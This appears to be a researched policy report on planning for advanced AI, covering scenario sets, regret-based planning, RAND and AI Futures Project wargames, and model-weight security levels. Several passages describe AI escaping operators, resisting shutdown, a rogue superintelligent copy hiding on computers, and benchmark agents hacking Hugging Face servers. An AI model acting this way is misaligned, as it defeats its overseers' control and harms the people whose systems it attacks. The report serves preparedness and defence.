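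Security can be worse in a scenario with less capable AI. "Open Frontier" has some of the least capable AI in the British set and scores 2 for security, while "Augmented Growth" has more capable AI and scores 5. In Open Frontier, anyone can download models nearly as good as the best and remove their safeguards. States and criminals automate cyber campaigns that last for weeks, and AI systems occasionally escape their operators and evade shutdown. The scenario fills the gap in the Ottawa set, and a planner who read only the fastest scenario would miss these threats.

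*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a narrower scope. It covers what AI will be able to do but not who will control it. In its four scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress slows, AI handles well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days. If it continues, AI handles many professional tasks that take a person a month. AGI and superintelligence appear only as "speculative" variants of the accelerating scenario. The experts consulted for the paper expected something like the slowing or continuing scenario, but all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible.

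The OECD paper's accelerating scenario uses the same kind of time-horizon curve that titotal criticised in the *AI 2027* timelines model. The scenario is therefore not fully independent of *AI 2027*, and agreement between the two is weak evidence that AI will accelerate.

| Set | Slowest future | Fastest future | Likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | AI in 2030 is barely better than in 2026 | Superintelligence by 2030, with or without human control | No figures, though they call a stall unlikely |
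| Government Office for Science | Progress slows after 2028 | AI outperforms experts from 2029 | None |
| Hobbs and colleagues | AI stays at about its 2025 level | Human-level or better by 2030 | None, but they report what experts expect |

Scenario sets also go out of date. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and published in February 2026. By then, the time horizon METR measured on software tasks was four times as long as in August 2025. AI progress could still stall, but in software it would now stall at a higher level than they describe.

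All three sets look ahead to 2030, which may be too late for the hardest case. In their November 2026 forecast, Lifland and colleagues give AI a substantial chance of reaching the level described in Take-Off before 2028, at least a year earlier than in the British scenario. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say their 2030 could just as well be 2027 or 2035, and warn that superintelligence might be only one or two years away. A planner can keep the story of Take-Off but move it to 2027, when a ministry will have to manage with roughly the staff, networks and contracts it has now.

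Policy Horizons Canada, the country's foresight unit, helped to run the Ottawa groups and has since published four scenarios of its own in *Foresight on AI* (2026). These focus more on longer-term risks and opportunities.

### Plans that survive a wrong forecast

A robust plan works acceptably in many futures, even if it is not the best plan for any of them. Defence analysts wanted such plans long before AI became a concern. In *National Security Planning in an Era of Uncertainty*, Davis (1989) proposed combining a core strategy with strategies for shaping the environment and hedging against uncertainty. He presented it that September, weeks before the Berlin Wall fell. For AI, the core strategy might be ordinary cyber defence, the shaping strategy might be safety agreements with rivals, and the hedge might be backup systems that work without AI.

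Davis (2012) reviewed how RAND learned to handle "deep uncertainty", situations in which planners don't know even the range of possible outcomes. In the monograph behind the Alexander Hamilton Society's *Driving in the Dark*, Richard Danzig argues that security planners should expect their predictions to fail, plan for several futures, and favour systems they can adapt quickly.

RAND has also produced a checklist of five problems for judging whether a plan covers enough. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony given to a US Senate subcommittee the day before the Ottawa workshop, Mitre (2025) said the Pentagon could use the problems to evaluate its next defence strategy. He asked what the government would do if a company announced that it could produce the equivalent of a million top programmers at the touch of a button.

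The NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), which summarizes Mitre's views, also includes his warning that progress on one problem can make another worse. The last column of the table gives examples of this, but they are not his.

| Problem | What AGI might do | How a remedy could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Give one country a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack that leaves its enemy unable to retaliate | Racing to get the weapon first increases instability |
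| Systemic shifts | Change what makes armed forces strong, to the benefit of countries that adopt AI well | Rapid adoption gives a misaligned AI more systems to control |
| Empowered nonexperts | Guide untrained people through making dangerous weapons | Restricting access to models slows useful adoption |
| Artificial entities | Act against its makers' intentions and resist shutdown | Pausing for safety tests lets a less careful rival get ahead |
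| Instability | Lead rivals to misjudge each other and start a war | Sharing information to build trust may reveal how to build better AI |

A ministry can test a plan against five scenarios and still overlook untrained attackers if every scenario is mainly about the United States and China. Going through the five problems on the checklist within each scenario takes longer but makes such an omission less likely.

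Some measures do well on both tests, mainly because they help a government find out what is happening. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a September 2025 meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol, where several participants thought uncertain timelines strengthened the case for planning early. The federation's suggestions afterwards included government testing of advanced AI, trusted channels for companies to report dangers, and a coordination centre partly modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) similarly argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

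### Calculating regret

The regret of a choice in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best choice for that future. Suppose a ministry could harden a data centre against attackers much more capable than today's. Hardening costs 2 in any future and prevents the damage such attackers would do. Waiting costs nothing if AI progress is slow and 10 if it is fast.

| | Cost if slow | Cost if fast | Regret if slow | Regret if fast |
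|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harden | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |

The largest possible regret is 2 for hardening and 8 for waiting, so a planner who wants to avoid large regrets will harden. The planner needs no forecast to apply this rule, but would still harden if the chance of fast AI were one in a thousand and the average loss from waiting were only 0.01.

If the probability of fast AI is p, waiting costs 10p on average. Hardening costs 2, so it is cheaper when p is above 20%. The planner only needs enough evidence to judge whether the probability is above or below that threshold. In the earlier invented example, the combined chance of AI outperforming top experts before 2028 rose from about 20% to 28% after a new report. If that counts as fast AI, the two options cost about the same before the report, and hardening was cheaper on average after it.

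Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments should prepare even if the chance of AGI within five years is only 5%, because so much is at stake. With the figures above, a 5% chance would not justify hardening, since the average loss from waiting would be 0.5. Hardening would be justified only if the damage exceeded 40 instead of 10. Their argument is therefore strong for catastrophes and cheap preparations, but it can't justify every expensive measure that someone connects with AGI.

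The ministry may also be able to prepare in stages. Suppose it spends 0.5 on designs and permits now, and another 3 on construction if signs of fast AI appear. The total is 0.5 if AI is slow and 3.5 if it is fast, so the largest regret is only 1.5. This choice has the lowest average cost when the chance of fast AI is between about 7% and 50%.

That assumes the warning comes early enough. If it comes too late half the time, leaving the ministry with the full damage of 10, the average cost in the fast future rises from 3.5 to 7. Staging is then the cheapest choice only if the probability of the fast future is between about 14% and 23%. The case for staging is weakest for measures with long lead times, because the warning has to come years ahead.

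### No-regrets measures and necessary bets

The ministry would regret spending 2 on hardening the data centre if AI stayed slow, so hardening is not strictly a no-regrets measure. But suppose hardening also stops ordinary criminals, who would otherwise cause damage of 3 in either future. Waiting then leads to damage of 3 if AI stays slow and 13 if it doesn't, while hardening still costs 2, so hardening is better in either future.

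Cass-Beggs and da Mota use the term more loosely, for actions that would probably be useful in most or all scenarios. Their list includes protecting whistleblowers, limiting access to tools for making biological material, and storing vital knowledge in physical form in case the internet fails. But a useful measure can still have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. For example, they also list limits on AI in key military decisions. Armed forces could regret those limits if many decisions count as "key", especially since autonomous weapons force them to re-equip even in the AI Stall scenario.

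Cass-Beggs and da Mota call measures for one particular scenario "necessary bets". For rogue superintelligence, these include emergency off switches, critical networks with no outside connection, and stockpiles of essential supplies. Planners would normally carry out the no-regrets measures and only prepare the bets. They think it may be necessary to start both as soon as possible, because AI could advance suddenly before a government had time to act.

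This makes sense for off switches and stockpiles, but some of their bets conflict. For AI Stall, they suggest removing regulations that hold back adoption. For Precarious Precipice, they suggest international limits on adoption if AI is pushing people out of too many decisions. A government can prepare for both, for example by drafting the limits and negotiating how other countries would verify them, but it can't fully do both at once.

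### Avoiding the hardest case

A broad set of scenarios makes it easy for officials to avoid the one they like least. They can spend most of their time on the moderate ones and still truthfully report that they considered Take-Off. The scenarios have no assigned likelihoods, so nobody can easily show that Take-Off received too little attention.

The usual way to choose measures is to prioritise those common to more than one scenario, as the Government Office for Science suggests departments might do. This saves money, but a measure needed only in the Take-Off scenario will rank low, however much damage it would prevent.

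In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) observe that security leaders rarely get to choose their crises. George W. Bush planned to reduce American commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11, and Joe Biden hoped for stable relations with Moscow until Russia invaded Ukraine. On this view, leaders should plan for the future they would least like to face.

But a single dated story has its own dangers. People who have seen a number tend to keep their own estimates close to it, even if they know it is unreliable. Officials who work only with *AI 2027* may prepare for a Chinese theft from one American company and overlook attackers who can download a powerful model legally. Danzig's warning also applies, since planners who settle on one expectation tend to base all their plans on it.

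Assuming the worst can also be dangerous. If the United States and China each assume that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage, both have a reason to strike first. Mitre warns that what countries believe about AGI could matter as much as what it can do. Protecting networks against the worst case carries little of this danger, but attacking a rival on the same assumption could start the war that planners wanted to prevent.

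The objection describes officials' behaviour well, but a ministry can address it and still keep the set of futures. It can require every major plan to include a written answer for the hardest scenario, at both an early and a late date. If the answer is that the plan would fail, ministers can decide whether to pay for something better or accept the risk. Officials may still write the answer without taking it seriously, but that is harder to do in a role-played exercise where colleagues are waiting for a decision.

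## Running an exercise: what AGI wargames do and what they have found

In most AGI wargames, about a dozen people sit around a table, hear that something alarming has happened, and try to agree on what the president should do. These are tabletop exercises, although organisers and journalists often call them wargames.

RAND used this format long before AGI became a policy topic. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six versions of an information warfare exercise that RAND ran between January and June 1995, set during a conflict between Iran and the United States over a threat to Saudi Arabia. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises apply the format to crises that advanced AI might cause. Rich Girven, one of the organisers, reported in October 2025 that RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times in a year. Players spent more than 1,400 hours in these two-hour exercises, which works out to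 13 or 14 players per exercise on average. *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND has since run hundreds of exercises.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* why RAND thinks AGI wargames are worth running. They expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, because AGI's effects could be very large but can't be predicted in detail. A government therefore can't legislate for them in advance, but it can practise responding to them.

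### From the opening question to the review

The designers begin with a question, which for RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario was how the US government should prepare for and respond to large cyberattacks by AI agents, whether a state controls the agents or nobody does. Smith and colleagues wanted to learn which judgements players would have to make, what capabilities they would wish they had, and what playbooks someone should write beforehand. A playbook is a plan for who does what in a particular kind of emergency.

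The organisers then recruit 10 to 16 people. Players need no preparation, so RAND can repeat the exercise with many groups. In Robot Insurgency, the players act as the National Security Council Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a security crisis. The facilitator plays the national security advisor, who has called the meeting. The person playing the treasury secretary, for example, should defend the Treasury's interests but doesn't have to imitate any real secretary.

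An expert gives the opening briefing. Day After scenarios are usually set 12 to 18 months in the future. Players assume that anything the briefing leaves out, including the weaknesses of computer networks, is the same as today, so officials can use what they already know. The Robot Insurgency briefing describes a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players question the expert, settle on objectives, and discuss options that RAND's designers wrote and attributed to the players' fictional staff.

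Partway through, the designers introduce a new event, called an inject. In Robot Insurgency, the inject is set one week later, when investigators confirm that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents do not communicate, have spread through computer systems around the world, and are taking over factories. Players advise the president again and reconsider their first advice. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to ask what could have prevented it.

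Notetakers record what players ask for, including things their arguments imply but nobody states directly. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs. Many organisers skip this stage. *AgentBnB* (2025), a paper on cybersecurity exercises, lists failing to record lessons and build them into later training as a common weakness of the format.

### Robot Insurgency and the problem of attribution

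RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months from the spring of 2025, with 50 players in all. The players' advice depended mainly on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted an international coalition, preferably including China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first turn could rule out the right response in the second.

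Players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They called these "no-regret" options, though the measures could still be wasted if nobody attacks.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. Private companies own most of these machines, and foreign firms made many of them. A compromised robot might ignore a remote command, so some players wanted switches built into the hardware. Players also did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

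In the second turn, every group wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Every group also wanted backups for critical systems and a back channel to China, set up before any crisis. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications by then, in which case officials could not coordinate any of this by ordinary means. Players disagreed most about the public's role. Some thought civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared they would destroy equipment needed for the response.

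A real but much smaller case raised a similar problem in July 2026, when AI agents running on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI reportedly did not notice the hacking until after the FBI had heard about it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Several Robot Insurgency players expected to rely on AI companies for expertise during an attack. A planner who runs the exercise now could add a scripted event in which a company sincerely but wrongly denies that its agents are involved.

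### Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the scenario, which starts with an intelligence report that China's Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has passed a threshold that it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

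Players first had to decide whether to believe the technical claims, which they had few ways to check. They discussed what was holding American companies back and often favoured investing capital and relaxing energy regulations. They also considered giving companies access to sensitive or classified data.

Players split over how dangerous it would be for China to reach AGI first. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if officials had to bypass normal government procedures. Those who worried more about the safety of the technology were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues found that the disagreement also depended on how each player defined AGI, because the definition affected how much time they thought they had.

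The exercise could not settle who was right. But ministers who argue about strategy may really disagree about a technical question, how long a lead in AGI would last, and a planner may find it quicker to ask each of them that directly. Players emphasised that the government should have its own ability to assess advanced AI at home and abroad, and a framework for working with the companies before one of them contacts it.

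*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, causing a pandemic, and several states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. They also weighed security against scientific and commercial progress, and discussed what would deter an attacker or cause a conflict to escalate.

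Their top priority was better biological surveillance to detect new diseases early. They also wanted to monitor the spread of such weapons and strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence. The case for surveillance is particularly good because it does not depend on whether models are restricted, and the same systems would help in a natural outbreak.

RAND has followed up mainly with more research. Smith and colleagues planned to rerun Robot Insurgency with changes, such as letting players attribute the attack quickly or giving the country better-protected infrastructure. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) uses observations from five RAND tabletop exercises, along with interviews and earlier research, to study how companies and civil society could reduce AI risks that governments are too slow to manage.

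### Playing the arrival of superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's game takes several hours to play and covers many months of AI development instead of a single crisis. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (June 2025), former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler described a game with about a dozen players. One played the US president, another played his chief of staff, and a single person represented everyone who works on AI safety. Adler played the AI.

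Each 30-minute round covers a few months. AI improves at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, whether or not the players agree with it, but they can change how people and governments respond. A member of the *AI 2027* team guides the game. Dice determine the AI's initial values, because the team believes that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. A bad roll gave Adler an AI that was not malicious but was supposed to choose its own survival over the good of humanity when the two conflicted.

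*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* gives a participant's account of another game based on *AI 2027*, held in Washington. The AI openly went rogue, and the players agreed to unplug every server in the world. This took a few months of game time, and by then a superintelligent copy was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that the AI would probably find a way to expand its power. They had also shut down the other AIs that might have been able to fight it.

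A useful question for planners from this game is how long it would take to switch off a large number of data centres in several countries. The defeat is weak evidence because the players decided through discussion that they had lost, and nobody measured how much a superintelligence could do with a few computers.

Two variants of the game show how much the outcome depends on the starting assumptions. In one, the US executive was more worried about AI and more competent than the designers expect in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. When the designers gave those qualities to China instead, the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and influence, so it could offer the United States little in exchange for a pause. The story also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. Each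 variant was a single game, and a bolder Chinese player might have done better.

Earlier games helped shape *AI 2027*, so a later game that uses its timetable and ends similarly is not independent evidence for the scenario.

### The Army's exercise without AGI

On 27 April 2026, the US Army held a half-day exercise at the Pentagon called AI TTX 2.0. The scenario, which did not involve AGI, was set in 2027 during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific. An adversary used AI to attack Army networks repeatedly, adapting to the defences faster than people could respond. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), the 14 technology executives who took part had to suggest existing AI tools that could help and ways to protect a mixture of old and new networks.

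The Special Competitive Studies Project, an outside organisation, designed the exercise as a seminar rather than a detailed simulation of the fighting. Each executive suggested how to handle the attack, then officers and officials asked questions, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*.

The follow-up was unusually concrete. The Army planned to try promising tools within 30 to 90 days, and to give some of them to two cyber defence units using money it had already set aside. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, wrote down 19 points, "and none of them are a product". He thought the most important was that the Army had to decide how much risk to accept from AI agents. His staff began work on a "risk continuum", a policy that could let agents act with less human supervision when an attack is more dangerous.

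An earlier exercise in September 2025, with about 15 chief executives, had led to Project ARIA. Under this project, the Army is working to supply AI to front-line units, automate its budgeting, and manage supply chains with AI.

The Army could act faster than RAND's players because its question was narrow and it could buy the tools itself. But its choice of participants was a weakness. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reported that they included executives from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and OpenAI. These companies sell cyber defences or AI, so their executives were unlikely to advise the Army to buy less of either. Eubank's list is more persuasive because it concerns staff and organisation rather than anything a vendor could deliver.

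Army officials concluded from their exercise that AI agents may need more freedom to act at machine speed. But RAND's players in Robot Insurgency mostly wanted ways to switch autonomous machines off, although some in every group also wanted AI-enabled cyber defence. A defence ministry probably needs both defensive agents that can act at machine speed and an emergency shutdown, and should find out whether the shutdown would disable those agents.

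In June 2024, CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, hosted the first federal exercise on an AI security incident. Participants told Axios that an attack on an AI system would require a different playbook from an ordinary hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). AI companies have also begun planning privately for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event, Curi reported in October 2026 (*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*).

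### What an exercise can show

An exercise is good at revealing that nobody knows who has the authority to do something. Senior officials may agree that they should shut down a fleet of delivery robots, then be unable to say who would give the order. A written plan could easily hide that problem. They may also discover that two departments each expect the other to call the company, or that the law requires an approval that would take days.

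Each apparent gap still needs checking, because players in a two-hour exercise work from memory, whereas a real Principals Committee has staff who can look things up. An office that sent nobody to the exercise may already have a list of vulnerable infrastructure, for example. In that case the problem is communication, which is easier to fix than a missing capability.

A tabletop exercise is less reliable on how long decisions take, because all the players are in the same room and the facilitator moves the story forward when the time is up. A ministry that wants to know how long it would take to disconnect a data centre could ask the responsible official to make the actual phone calls, stopping just before the final order.

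Agreement between groups is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If only half of all possible groups would ask for a back channel to China, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that four groups chosen at random would all ask for one. RAND's groups also weren't a random sample. By RAND's count, 33 of the 50 Robot Insurgency players were analysts from RAND or other research organisations, and in one run such analysts made up 11 of the 12 players. The fourth group consisted entirely of current and former government principals and staff, so its agreement with the others on the main points is stronger evidence.

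*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that facilitators oversaw over four years. The game, Intelligence Rising, lets players explore possible AI futures. The paper reports that AI races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks. With 43 games, one unusual group is less likely to have produced these patterns. However, all the games used the same basic simulation, so if its rules exaggerate the danger of racing, running more games would not correct the error. The findings also rely on the facilitators' experience of running the game.

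### What it cannot show

Planners cannot learn from wargames how likely a crisis is or when it will happen, however many they run. In Robot Insurgency, rogue agents attack in every run because the designers wrote the scenario that way. At best, the players' behaviour is evidence about what officials would do if such an attack occurred. The scenario was set in late 2025 or early 2026, and no attack on that scale occurred, but this hardly counts against an exercise whose purpose, in Girven's words, was "not prediction but preparedness".

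Organisers may have strong views on how likely a scenario is, but those views can't come from the exercise itself. *OpenAI, Anthropic prepare for public backlash after catastrophic AI event* (The News International, 2026) reports that AI leaders expect a major real-world incident within 6 to 12 months. A planner should judge that forecast by the leaders' evidence for it, not by how many exercises they have run.

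Exercises also can't show how an advanced AI would behave. Adler, who played the AI, acknowledged that his plans were probably all worse than a superintelligence's would be. A human player might also give the AI human motives, such as pride or a wish to make the game exciting. The odds set by dice only reflect the designers' beliefs. If four faces of a six-sided die mean the AI is misaligned, it will be misaligned in about two thirds of games, but that frequency isn't evidence about real AI systems.

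Evidence of that kind has to come from testing the systems themselves, and it is still limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such tests, found only weak support for the claim that current and near-term models have the properties that loss-of-control scenarios require. According to the review, the support is weak because the tests are immature, so this finding does not show that the risk is low.

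### How the design shapes the result

Every exercise takes something for granted so that players have a problem to discuss. This also rules out some conclusions before anyone sits down.

| Exercise | What the designers assumed | What players could not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Rogue agents spread worldwide within a week | That early action would have contained them |
| Two Moonshots | China starts a huge AGI programme | That China has no interest in a race |
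| Viral Uplift | AI helps to create a virus that causes a pandemic | That AI can't help to make dangerous viruses |
| AI Futures Project's game | AI improves as fast as in *AI 2027* | That governments have a decade to prepare |
| AI TTX 2.0 | Attacks adapt faster than people can respond | That human defenders are fast enough |

The choice of crises can reflect what an organisation and its funders worry about. Smith and colleagues deliberately emphasised loss of control because people often describe the potential harm as very large. Donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long supported work on catastrophic AI risks, helped to fund the research. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, which may well be true. Still, a planner who relied only on RAND's published exercises would read more about rogue AI than about failures such as a ministry's AI tools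 not working.

In RAND's format, the second turn follows a prepared script, so different groups face the same crisis and analysts can compare their advice. But players never learn whether their first decisions would have helped. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, players can change the course of events, so someone has to decide what each action achieves.

The umpire's judgement can determine the result. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) describes an experiment on how umpires rule, using an exercise about the Hugging Face break-in. For each action, the umpire sets a difficulty and a modifier, then the computer rolls a 20-sided die. The action succeeds if the roll plus the modifier reaches the difficulty. With a modifier of 2, a roll of 10 succeeds if the umpire sets the difficulty at 12 but fails if another umpire sets it at 15, and the chance of success drops from 55% to 40%.

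Each of the four findings published from the original exercise came from a single event in the game, so a different roll or a stricter umpire could have changed the result. Organisers should therefore record every ruling and the reason for it, as the software in this experiment does, so that others can check whether an important conclusion depends on a particular ruling.

A ministry can test how much one of its assumptions matters by running the exercise with two similar groups and changing only that assumption. For example, one group might learn in the first turn that the attack came from a rogue AI, while the other has to guess. If the first group gives much better advice, faster attribution is probably worth funding. If both groups get stuck because nobody can order a shutdown, the ministry should fix that first.

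## Turning a scenario into security measures and triggers

An exercise may convince officials that someone could steal a powerful AI model. To act on that conclusion, a security team needs a requirement that states what to protect, from whom, by what date and how well.

### From a stolen model to a requirement

In *AI 2027*, the asset is the model's weights. RAND (2024) explains why a thief would want them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running it cost less than half a cent per thousand word fragments. Someone who copies the weights pays only the running cost and can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

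Weights are also easier to guard than ideas that employees can pass on from memory. A model's weights fill terabytes, and few people need to read them in full. Copying a hypothetical two-terabyte model takes about five and a half hours at 100 megabytes a second, but about 230 days at 100 kilobytes a second. A company that limits how fast data can leave its servers may therefore have months to notice a theft.

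The planner then chooses the attacker. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese state uses an insider's login, but a state has many other options. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins, and notes that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device, however good the company's passwords are.

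The deadline for a security measure should be when the weights become valuable enough for the relevant attacker to make a serious attempt to steal them. This may be well before AGI. In *AI 2027*, China steals the model a month before coding is fully automated, so a company that used the forecast for superintelligence as its deadline would finish too late.

A model also needs close protection only for a limited time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues for slower development. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If that is right, a stolen model puts China at most about a year ahead of where it would have been anyway, so a company has to guard each new model closely for about that long.

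With these choices made, the requirement might read: "Before we train a model that can do most of our AI research, we must be able to protect its weights from a top-priority operation by a leading state." The company can test whether it meets the requirement by paying skilled outsiders to try to steal the weights.

The planner can check the proposed measures by trying to write a detailed, plausible scenario in which they succeed. Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026) call this "scenario scrutiny" in *AI 2040* and expect most AI policies to fail the test. For weight security, the planner would soon have to explain who pays for the new data centre, where researchers work during construction, and why the company doesn't postpone the move when a rival releases a better model.

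### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, then defined five levels of protection, each based on the attackers it should usually stop. The last column of the table gives one example of what a company adds at each level.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of an added measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Staff need more than a password to log in |
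| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights stay on servers, never on personal computers |
| 3 | Major criminal groups and disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights sit on a completely isolated network, except when serving customers |

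At the upper levels, RAND assumes that some defences will fail. It asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the others.

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5 and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which some thought unnecessary or impractical.

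Planners should treat RAND's level 5 as a design goal, because meeting every item on its list would not prove that a company could keep out a determined state. RAND also does not specify which models need which level, so planners have to decide that from a scenario or some other judgement about what harm someone could do with the model.

The leading company in *AI 2027* is at level 3 when China attacks, and real companies seem to be no further ahead. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, and that a few might be starting on level 4, but stressed that companies do not publish this information. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had reached the equivalent of level 3.

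Work on level 5 has begun. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first version of a standard for data centres that must keep out the most capable states while letting researchers work productively. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is building prototypes, and security teams at AI companies are trying to improve protection without slowing development. They may manage this at the lower levels, but RAND expected level 4 to require much larger sacrifices of convenience and productivity than the levels below it.

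RAND's levels are also dated, because they sort attackers by the money, skill and staff they had in 2024, when only a state could afford a large team of expert hackers. If AI can do much of that team's work, a criminal group may soon be able to attack as a state does. A company that nominally meets level 3 should ask whether it could stop a criminal group equipped with the best current AI, which is a harder test than RAND's experts had in mind.

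### Calculating the cost of being late

The chance that a security measure will come too late is the forecast probability that the threat will arrive before the measure is ready. The same forecast shows how much finishing sooner would reduce that chance.

Suppose a company starts a 30-month programme in January 2027 to protect its weights against a leading state. It will finish in mid-2029, or in mid-2028 if it pays extra. The extra money makes a difference only if the threat arrives between those dates. If the threat arrives earlier, both versions are late, and if it arrives later, both are in time. The value of finishing a year sooner is:

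V = [P(mid-2029) − P(mid-2028)] × L

P is the probability that the threat has arrived by a given date, and L is the loss that protection would prevent if ready in time.

A forecaster with short timelines gives a 75% chance of arrival by mid-2028 and 85% by mid-2029, while one with long timelines gives 15% and 25%. Both give a 10% chance of arrival in the year between, so both value finishing a year sooner at 10% of the loss avoided. If the loss is $5 billion, each should be willing to pay up to $500 million for the speed-up. A board could therefore approve the money without agreeing on timelines.

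This result assumes that the whole loss happens as soon as the threat arrives, so late protection prevents none of it. That is roughly right for the theft of a single model, since a company can't take back stolen weights, but it is wrong for attacks that continue month after month. Suppose attackers cause $5 billion of damage a year until the protection is ready. If they arrive before mid-2028, finishing the protection a year sooner prevents a full year of damage, and if they arrive during the following year, it prevents half a year of damage on average. The forecaster with short timelines then expects to avoid 0.8 years of damage, or $4 billion, and the one with long timelines expects to avoid 0.2 years, or $1 billion.

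Even when the two forecasters agree about the speed-up, they may want different measures. Suppose the company could also put simpler protection in place by mid-2027 that would prevent 40% of the loss. The forecaster with short timelines gives a 45% chance that the threat arrives before then, and the one with long timelines gives 5%. If late protection is worthless and the threat is certain to arrive eventually, each option prevents the following share of the loss on average:

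| Option | With short timelines | With long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Full programme, ready in mid-2029 | 15% | 75% |
| Simple protection, ready in mid-2027 | 22% | 38% |
| Both | 31% | 83% |

If the company can afford only one protection, someone who expects the threat soon should prefer the simple one. This is easy to overlook because the people most alarmed about AI often ask for the largest programmes. If those programmes take years, short timelines make them less valuable and make quick, imperfect measures more valuable.

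RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before investing in the next, because each costs much more than the last. It makes an exception for a company that needs to climb several levels within a few years. RAND advises such a company to identify the measures that take longest and start them while it is still working on the lower levels.

### Which triggers leave enough time

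A company may be unwilling to pay for a data centre that can withstand a superpower before it has a model that would be a top-priority target for one. It can instead prepare the plans and wait for a trigger before building. This works only if the warning comes early enough for the right people to hear of it, decide what to do, and put the measure in place.

Suppose AI begins to speed up research noticeably a year before a state makes a serious attempt to steal the AI. If officials hear about the speed-up after four months and take two months to decide, six months remain. A company can remove many people's access and slow its outgoing connections in that time, but it can't build a new data centre. Projects that take longer than six months therefore have to start before a trigger of this kind, and officials can use the trigger only to decide whether to continue them.

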